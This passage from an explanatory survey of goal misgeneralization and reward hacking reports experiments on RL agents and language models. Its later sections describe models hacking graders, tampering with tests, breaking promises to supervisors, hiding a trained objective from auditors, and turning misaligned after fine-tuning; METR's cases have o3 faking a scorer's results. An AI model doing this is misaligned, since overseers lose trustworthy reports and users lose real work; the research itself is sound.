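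Shah and colleagues trained one agent in games of 25 steps and tested it in games of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in training. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept favoring shields over apples. An agent trained in games of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in games of 200 steps.

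In another experiment, the agent kept learning throughout, so there was no separate test. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first it was so bad at chopping that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at it, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before continued training corrected its goal and it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could die out completely, it drove them to extinction, and more training couldn't correct the goal because the damage was irreversible.

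Shah and colleagues also describe a failure that involved no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still asked "What's 6?" before answering. A system that learns from a prompt, like one that learns from rewards, can pick up a pattern that fits all the examples but fails on new cases.

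### What a maze-solving network tracks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five region. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner separate at some point, so that the agent has to choose between them.

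The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the others it usually carried on towards the corner. Mini and colleagues predicted which it would do with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the distance between the cheese and the corner, and the distance between the cheese and the point of choice, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance still mattered after they accounted for the number of steps, so cheese just behind a wall attracted the agent more than its walking distance would suggest.

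They then searched inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*. They moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose high values followed it.

A channel could track the position of the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so the researchers tested whether the eleven channels influence its choices. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in those channels with values from another. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry other information.

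When Mini and colleagues set just one of the 256 values in one channel to 5.5, the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The agent was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

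They could also weaken the attraction by recording the network's activations with and without cheese in the same maze, then subtracting the difference while the agent chose its moves. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. With the difference subtracted, the agent often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. The subtraction may therefore have hidden the cheese from the rest of the network without changing how strongly the agent would pursue cheese it detected.

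The study gives better evidence than behaviour alone that a trained network can represent a target and use that representation to act. It doesn't support the idea that the network stores a single goal that somebody could look up. Several parts of the network tracked the cheese, and whether the agent went to it depended on the layout of the maze.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

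Even if random coin positions in 2% of levels can fix the problem, designers don't always know which unusual levels to add to a training set, and adding a few may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examine both difficulties in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

When one training house in a hundred had its dock in the kitchen, the robot that went to the front door averaged only 0.01 less than the one that went to the dock. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it could produce either robot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the error allowed in training, some policy counts as good enough in training and still pursues the proxy afterwards.

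Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible expected return in a level and the return the agent gets. Another part of the training program, the opponent, searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The front-door robot has a regret of 1 in any house where the dock is in the kitchen, so the opponent keeps choosing such houses until the robot changes. The approach is called minimax expected regret because the aim is to minimize the worst regret an opponent can find.

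An opponent that looked only for low scores would waste training on mazes where walls cut off the cheese. Every policy scores 0 in those mazes, so the regret is also 0, and a regret-based opponent drops them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its return on any mixture of the available levels is within the same margin of the best possible. The simplest form of the theorem assumes that the policy can see everything about the level. The guarantee can be weaker when some information is hidden.

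The experiments compared ordinary training with several regret-based methods in three grid games. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. The share of levels that separated the goal from the proxy was zero in some runs and ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten in others.

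In the corner game and in keys and chests, ordinary training kept producing agents that pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun doesn't apply to every game. Every regret-based method produced the right goal in the corner game at 1%, and some did so at a smaller share. The best of them succeeded in all three games at every share above zero.

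That version had an unrealistic advantage because it calculated the exact regret with a program that solved each maze. Without such a program, the opponent has to estimate regret by comparing the agent's recent results with its best result so far in that level. This worked badly in keys and chests. An agent that wastes time on surplus keys rarely gets a high score by luck, so its best result is poor and the estimated regret is small. The opponent therefore skips the levels that would correct the agent's behavior. With this estimate, the most flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

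The opponent also can't choose a level it can't find. When the training set had no separating levels, the method worked only if the opponent could create them by editing levels, for instance by moving the cheese. A company that trained its vacuum robot this way would need to be able to simulate a house with the dock in the kitchen, even if no one there had thought of trying one.

A more serious limitation is that regret-based training relies on the reward being correct in the unusual levels. In the earlier example of the house where the dock is unplugged and bumping into a radiator sets off the reward, a robot that goes to the dock has high regret, as measured by the reward it receives. The opponent would pick that house, and training there would teach the robot to bump into the radiator. Regret-based training can correct a wrong goal when the reward is reliable, but it could teach the robot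 to pursue a faulty reward.

### Preferences after one or two rounds of training

The experiments so far show that agents can learn a proxy, but don't let us predict which one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the proxy from an agent's training history. Their agents moved through small mazes to an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

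Three colours and four shapes gave twelve possible goals, and Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, leaving out blue because it would have mirrored red. This produced 12 + 96 = 108 agents for the main analysis. For a later part of the study, they trained others with an unrewarded object also in the maze, 298 agents in all.

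To find out what the agents had come to prefer, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They added a fourth colour and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each pair was a separate test environment in which every agent played 100 mazes.

Training had never required most of these choices, so the agents could have made them erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Averaged over the larger set of agents, and leaving out near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs. Most of an agent's choices therefore fitted a single ranking. On average, most objects scored lower than reaching no object, so the agents did not pursue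 every object.

Shape generally affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red objects. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

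A second round of training didn't erase the preferences learned in the first. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still had strong preferences for blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent developed a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

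### Predicting what an agent will prefer

The result with the red cross resembles blocking in Kamin's rats, and Brown and Young took part of their inspiration from the Rescorla–Wagner rule. They assume that an agent's behaviour depends on a small set of hidden weights, and that an object's value is the sum of what its colour and shape contribute. If two objects have values *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that the agent reaches the first one is

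e^a / (e^a + e^b + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. They then simulate training on these weights instead of on the network's 4.8 million parameters. The simulated agent gets a bonus for being somewhat unpredictable, which stops the value of the rewarded object from rising beyond a target of 1/τ, where τ is the size of the bonus.

When the goal is the only object in the maze, training until the weights settle changes them from **w**₀ to

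**w** = **w**₀ + [(1/τ − **φ** · S**w**₀) / ‖Sᵀ**φ**‖²] Sᵀ**φ**.

Here **φ** lists the features of the rewarded object, and the table of numbers S describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. The term in round brackets is the difference between the target and the object's current value. Geometrically, the rule is a projection, so it makes the smallest change to the weights that brings the object's value to the target.

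In an idealized case, the agent learns all features equally fast and never confuses them, the weights start at 0, and the target is 2. The rule then splits the gap between an object's value and the target equally between the object's colour and its shape. A red cross starts with a value of 0, which is 2 below the target, so red and cross each gain 1. When training switches to a black cross, its value is already 1 because it is a cross, so black and cross gain only 0.5 each.

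| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

The agent now values the red cross at 2.5 and the black cross at 2, although the second round rewarded only the black cross. That round contained no red objects, so it could not lower the value of red. In a maze with both crosses, the formula predicts that the agent reaches the red cross 59% of the time and the black cross 36%.

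Training on the black cross alone would have given black a weight of 1. The earlier training on the red cross reduced this to 0.5, because the cross shape already accounted for half of the target. If the two rounds had come in the opposite order, the black cross, not the red one, would have ended with a value of 2.5. Oddly, more training on the red cross would lower its value from 2.5 to the target of 2.

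Real networks don't learn all features equally fast. In the fitted model, the relative strengths are about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. If we ignore confusion between features, a target of 2 for a red cross would divide into 1.33 for the cross and 0.67 for red. For a red diamond, red would get 1.13 and the diamond 0.87. This reproduces the exception among the agents trained on one goal, where the shape mattered more for the red cross and the colour mattered more for the red diamond.

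The full model uses 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents. The table compares its average prediction error with those of simpler versions, where 0 is perfect. The last column shows a harder test, in which Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one round of training and then predicted the preferences of agents with two.

| Model | Error on all agents | Error on two-round agents after fitting to one-round agents |
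|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's earlier goals clearly help to predict its preferences. The order in which it learned them helps much less, although swapping the order did change the preferences of agents whose two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not yet describe this effect properly. A model that adds separate values for colour and shape would have an error of 0.125 even with the best possible weights for each agent, so some preferences must depend on particular combinations of the two.

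All the agents used the same network design and learning algorithm and solved the same kind of maze. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, from a single random starting point. Averaging over many training histories partly compensates for the single runs, but one agent's unusual preference could be an accident of its starting parameters. The finding about shape may not extend even to other maze games, since Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the object with the right colour to the one with the right shape.

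## Experiments that change what language models are rewarded for

Some coding models pass tests by overwriting them instead of fixing the program. This is reward hacking, but it can happen for different reasons. The model may have learned a trick that was rewarded in training, it may be acting on a belief about what its grader rewards, or training on cheating may have changed its character more broadly. The table shows the behavior each explanation predicts in new situations.

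| Why the model overwrites tests | It believes that a person will read the code | It knows of a flaw in the grading of a new task | Someone asks for advice, with no grader involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned trick | Overwrites the tests anyway | Ignores the flaw | Gives a normal answer |
| Belief about the grader | Writes code the reader will like | Exploits the flaw | Unclear |
| Change of character | May still cheat | May exploit the flaw | May give dishonest or harmful advice |

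More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Researchers have tried to separate them by changing a model's rewards, its training examples or its beliefs about the grader, and then testing it on something else. Most of these experiments use *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.

### Gridworlds in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. The model sees a grid of characters and a list of possible moves, but the prompt doesn't explain the goal or the rewards. Several environments have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

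In Boat Race, the agent should drive laps around a track. It earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect reward by stepping on and off a single tile. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth between two squares, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was doing so. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4 on the observed reward and 12.7 on the hidden reward. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from Alibaba, drove laps and averaged 24.1 on the observed reward and 48.4 on the hidden reward. Skilled pursuit of reward can't explain GPT-5-mini's behaviour, because it earned less observed reward than a model that did what the designers wanted.

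In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a square that reduces the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. Crossing it counts as a violation in the hidden score either way. All four large models tested took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there. A model that acted on beliefs about supervision should have taken the detour when the supervisor was there, although the prompt did not explain what the supervisor did.

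High hidden scores can also mislead. In an environment that tests whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3, close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption square because it mistook the square for an object to pick up.

These models hadn't trained on the gridworlds, and some of their failures may reflect an unclear task. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They also trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models scored close to the minimum on both measures. Afterwards, the two largest earned about 22 in observed reward in Boat Race but close to 0 in hidden reward, because they had learned to step on and off one tile repeatedly.

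The training algorithm compares four attempts from the same starting point and strengthens the behavior in those that earn more than the group's average. Suppose three attempts each earn 22 by going back and forth, and the fourth earns 10 by driving half a lap. The average is 19, so the algorithm strengthens the back-and-forth movement and weakens the half lap. The models never completed a lap in training, so the algorithm had no full lap to strengthen, even though Çağatan and Zhao estimate the best possible observed reward at about 50.

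In Boat Race, the models failed to learn the behaviour the designers wanted because of the same limitation that Turner expected to stop learners from tampering with their rewards. Crediting individual steps, showing the model more of its past moves and rewarding unpredictability didn't help. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the unsafe shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.

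A correct reward can produce a bad habit in the same way. In one environment, where the agent has to cross an island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water because they lost a point for every step and drowning ended the game sooner than wandering did.

The gridworld results best fit the learned-trick explanation, but they don't show what happens when a model already knows a good deal about cheating and graders.

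### When misbehaviour spreads

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. The models also began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before fine-tuning but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. How the behaviour spreads from one task to another is still unclear.

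Insecure code alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause the effect. According to a referee's summary in the paper's *Peer Review File*, it didn't appear when users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. Someone who writes flawed code for a security class is being helpful, unlike someone who slips the same code into a customer's program. The model may therefore have learned about the kind of assistant that would write such code unasked, as well as how to write it.

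Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, so these results don't show whether rewarded cheating spreads in the same way. Researchers at Anthropic have studied that question with reinforcement learning. In the 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues that Turner cites, training on milder cheating occasionally led to reward tampering, a more serious form.

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to hack their rewards in a realistic training set-up also became misaligned in other ways (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Further training on human feedback removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of such tests before the extra training could still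 misbehave in 14% of them afterwards.

MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model's original training text links cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding cheating would strengthen the other behaviour too. If they are right, developers might be able to prevent this wider effect by changing what cheating implies about the model.

### Giving the model permission to cheat

In *inoculation prompting*, developers instruct the model in its training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning models on examples that taught both something useful and something harmful.

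In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on programming problems. Each problem came with a single test case, and every example solution passed it by storing the right answer instead of computing it. They trained the inoculated version on the same solutions, but with prompts that asked for code that works only on the given test case. They then gave both models ordinary prompts and checked their code against two more test cases.

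The inoculated model cheated less and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than the model had before training, although every solution it trained on was a cheat. It could apparently still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those solutions. Adding unrelated instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt after training.

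The two-action policy described earlier suggests one reason this might work. Training a model to imitate an action is like giving it a reward of +1 for that action, which raises its preference for the action by 1 minus the action's probability. An example of cheating therefore raises the preference for cheating by 0.99 if the model cheats 1% of the time without an instruction, but by only 0.20 if an instruction already makes it cheat 80% of the time. With the instruction, training changes the model less, so less of the change can carry over to ordinary prompts.

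Wichers and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. In four of their five comparisons, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But none of the instructions made the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheat before training, and they still worked. That model may have learned to cheat when it saw the instruction, which would mean the instruction could still trigger cheating after training.

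The wording of an inoculation can matter a great deal. In another test, a model learned to agree with users about mathematics because the users in its training examples were always right. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well as an inoculation, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried inoculation in reinforcement learning, by telling the model that the cheating was allowed. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced the spread of misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the technique to train its Claude models. The reduction supports the idea that cheating changes a model's character partly because of what the cheating implies about the model. The tests left out the instruction that the model saw in training, so they don't show that the misbehaviour has gone.

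### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They call this *conditional misalignment* and found it after each of three common fixes: diluting the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the prompts so that the behaviour seems acceptable.

In the simplest example, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

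The table compares answers to ordinary questions with answers to questions that contained a cue. For insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, even though the questions weren't about programming.

| Training | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
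| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code that users asked for, for teaching or similar purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% (cue: a request for class materials) |

Training on harmless chats afterwards worked far better than mixing them in, though a small effect remained. The last row qualifies the earlier finding that insecure code does no wider harm when users ask for it. GPT-4o showed almost no wider harm in that case, so the result also depends on the model.

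Inoculation produced less predictable cues. In one experiment, the training examples included 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his favourite composer, and the inoculation instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the fine-tuned models called themselves Hitler in 31% of their answers when asked their name in the format of the training examples. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so without the instruction, but did so close to 100% of the time when the experimenters put it back. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, could also bring the behaviour back.

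These rates varied widely between training runs. The wider misbehaviour changed much less than the name did. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers to general questions 6% of the time without the instruction and 13% with it, compared with 11% for uninoculated models. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the Hitler answers in every run unless the wording of the test was very similar to that of the prompt.

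Dubiński and colleagues then tried to find out why Anthropic's results looked better. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs, whereas these experiments had mostly used answers from elsewhere. So they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or another model's. When they restored the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of the replies to general questions were misaligned after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on the other model's. Training on its own outputs also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

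Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced misalignment. With the inoculation prompt restored, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when trained on examples with reasoning, and 6.3% when trained on the same examples without it. The reasoning often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, so it may have worked as a longer inoculation. Anthropic's models also used written reasoning in training, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning, so we can't infer from their rates how much conditional misalignment remains in Claude.

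*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a possible repair. After inoculating a model, the researchers restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to answer as it would have without the prompt. This requires knowing the cue, and while a developer knows which inoculation prompt it used, it may not know that a few bad examples about fish got into its training data.

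When a model is misaligned only under certain conditions, it is hard to tell whether it has learned a trick or changed in character. Dubiński and colleagues' models gave harmful advice and extreme opinions on many subjects when shown a Python template, much like models without any fix. If a model misbehaves only when it sees such a template, this broad misalignment may look like a narrow habit picked up from programming tasks.

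### A model trained to please its grader

None of these experiments shows whether a model acts on beliefs about its grader. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model that does. They made up 52 flaws in the reward models that companies use to train language models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to Python code with an unusual style of variable names.

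The researchers first trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and research papers that described the flaws. This taught the model about the flaws but didn't make it exploit them much more often. They then used examples and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the flaws, leaving the other five out of this second stage.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five remaining flaws much more often, even though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Learning 47 separate tricks wouldn't explain this increase. Without the invented documents, the same training had a much smaller effect on how often the model exploited those five flaws, so the information in the documents mattered.

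A further test used flaws the model had not read about before. Marks and colleagues put several news articles in a prompt, including one about a newly discovered flaw in reward models, and asked the model about a different article. The model sometimes exploited the new flaw in its answer, for instance by formatting ordinary text as computer code. When an article instead described the preferences of mathematicians or academic reviewers, the model was less likely to follow them, so it hadn't simply become more suggestible.

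Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide its objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded. One researcher did so in 90 minutes by checking which of the network's internal features became active when the model read a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors". One of those features responded to text about flaws in reward models and led the researcher to the invented documents. Another team, which was not allowed to use such features, got the model to continue a made-up private note about what it should avoid mentioning. Its continuations mentioned reward models and a fictional Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the training data.

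The fourth team could only talk to the model. It spent more than 70 hours of researchers' time and never found the objective, although the model would have described the Oxford study if the team had asked about it directly. The team noticed many odd habits, but without access to the training data, it couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model to have each one separately.

The audit shows that researchers can find a hidden objective, but in some ways this one was unusually easy to find. The key information appeared in plain words in one out of every 10,000 documents the teams received. If a model learned its beliefs about graders during ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training produces this objective, since Marks and colleagues deliberately trained the model to have it.

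### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to look for the same tendency in models that nobody had trained to have it. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Since a reward-seeking model can behave like a well-intentioned one in training, the method makes the model believe that the grader rewards one thing and somebody else wants another.

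Their main tests use harmless choices of programming style. In Python, for example, a program can build a list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer loop. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about an imaginary world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
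2. It writes a matching set in which the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model they want to test on each set.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The difference is the *grader gap*:

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards loops).

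If the gap is large and positive, the model follows the grader even when users want the opposite. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the copies have no example to imitate.

The opposing preference is necessary because a model might otherwise assume that users like whatever the grader rewards. In that case, a model that wanted to please users would also switch to comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments that described only one party's preference.

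Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may recognize that it is being tested. In one case, a model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. Its answer alone would have looked like evidence against reward-seeking.

### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, in both directions, with each of three choices of style.

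The gaps in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, grew between the early and late checkpoints, while the gaps between users, leadership and the law changed much less. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have affected all the parties. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some of the longer tasks.

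A follow-up experiment replaced programming style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without it. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
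|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Differences between percentages understate changes near 0% or 100%, so Højmark and colleagues compare the logarithms of the odds for most of their style tests. The two checkpoints also differ widely by this measure. For the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded completion, compared with about 68 times as high for the late one.

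After reading that the grader rewarded completion, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, close to its rate before it read any documents. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty reduced the rate to 9%. We would expect this if the model had already assumed that completion was what counted. The 9% isn't evidence of good intentions either, because in that condition the model usually kept its promise even though leadership supposedly preferred completion.

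A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The early checkpoint's exact rates are harder to interpret because both sets of documents reduced its promise-breaking well below the original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

The model's motive was sometimes explicit in its reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, gives an example in which a user asks a checkpoint from late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should satisfy the grader and answers 4. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

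### Checking the measurement

To test whether the method measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three kinds of task, it still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and separate tests suggested that the user version had learned its new preference least well.

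A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Training rewarded code that passed its tests, and both learned to edit the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

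This helps to distinguish a learned trick from a belief about the grader. We would not expect a model that had learned only to edit test files to change its programming style when documents described a new grader preference. Both models changed their style, although Kimi K2.5 changed only slightly. Rewarded cheating can therefore make a model more responsive to graders in general, much as MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it can make a model behave worse in general.

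A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked, and the models often failed to recall the documents during complicated tasks. A model might therefore show no gap either because it isn't reward-seeking or because it didn't recall the relevant belief. Fine-tuning could also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks.

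The method also can't show whether a model values reward as an end or as a means to something else. Suppose one model wants the grader's approval for its own sake, and another wants approval only because a low score might lead developers to retrain it. Both will break a promise if they believe the grader rewards completion and keep it if they believe the grader rewards honesty, so they have the same grader gap.

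To tell whether a model values approval for itself or seeks it to avoid retraining, an experimenter would have to change the model's beliefs about what approval leads to. For example, the documents could say that developers delete the grades without using them. A model that values approval for itself would still seek it, while the other would no longer have a reason to. Højmark and colleagues' documents changed only what the grader rewards, so the late checkpoint's behaviour fits both possibilities.

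## Agents observed in use and in company tests

Højmark and colleagues could separate a model's beliefs about its grader from its beliefs about users because they chose what each copy of the model read. No such comparison is available for agents that misbehave in use or in a company's routine tests. These cases are more realistic than designed experiments, but observers have to infer the agent's goal from the situations that happened to arise.

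### A boat that didn't finish the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% above that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

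The agent did very well on the specified objective, so the fault lay in the objective, as it did with the bicycle that rode in circles. The agent's own goal is less clear. It might have learned to raise its score, to hit targets or just to steer in a circle in that lagoon, and all three would look the same in the game it trained on. OpenAI didn't report testing what the boat would do if the targets stopped reappearing. A boat with a habit of circling would have kept circling, while one that sought targets would have left the lagoon.

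OpenAI suggested that the agent could have learned from human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race, and that even a little human feedback might have stopped the circling.

### Models that know what the user wanted

Unlike the boat agent, which had no concept of a race, language models have learned a good deal about what people want, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation when they cheat. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, gave several models programming and AI research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scoring code had already computed the correct answer, so o3 wrote a program that found this answer in the running scorer and returned it. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed for accurate timing, which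 made the program look almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its actions were what the user wanted. METR also added instructions to the prompt for one research task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of the 20 runs.

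The ten answers show that o3 could recognize the cheat when asked about it, but not that it was considering the user's wishes when it made the plan. METR also warns that the model could probably tell the scientific scenario was contrived.

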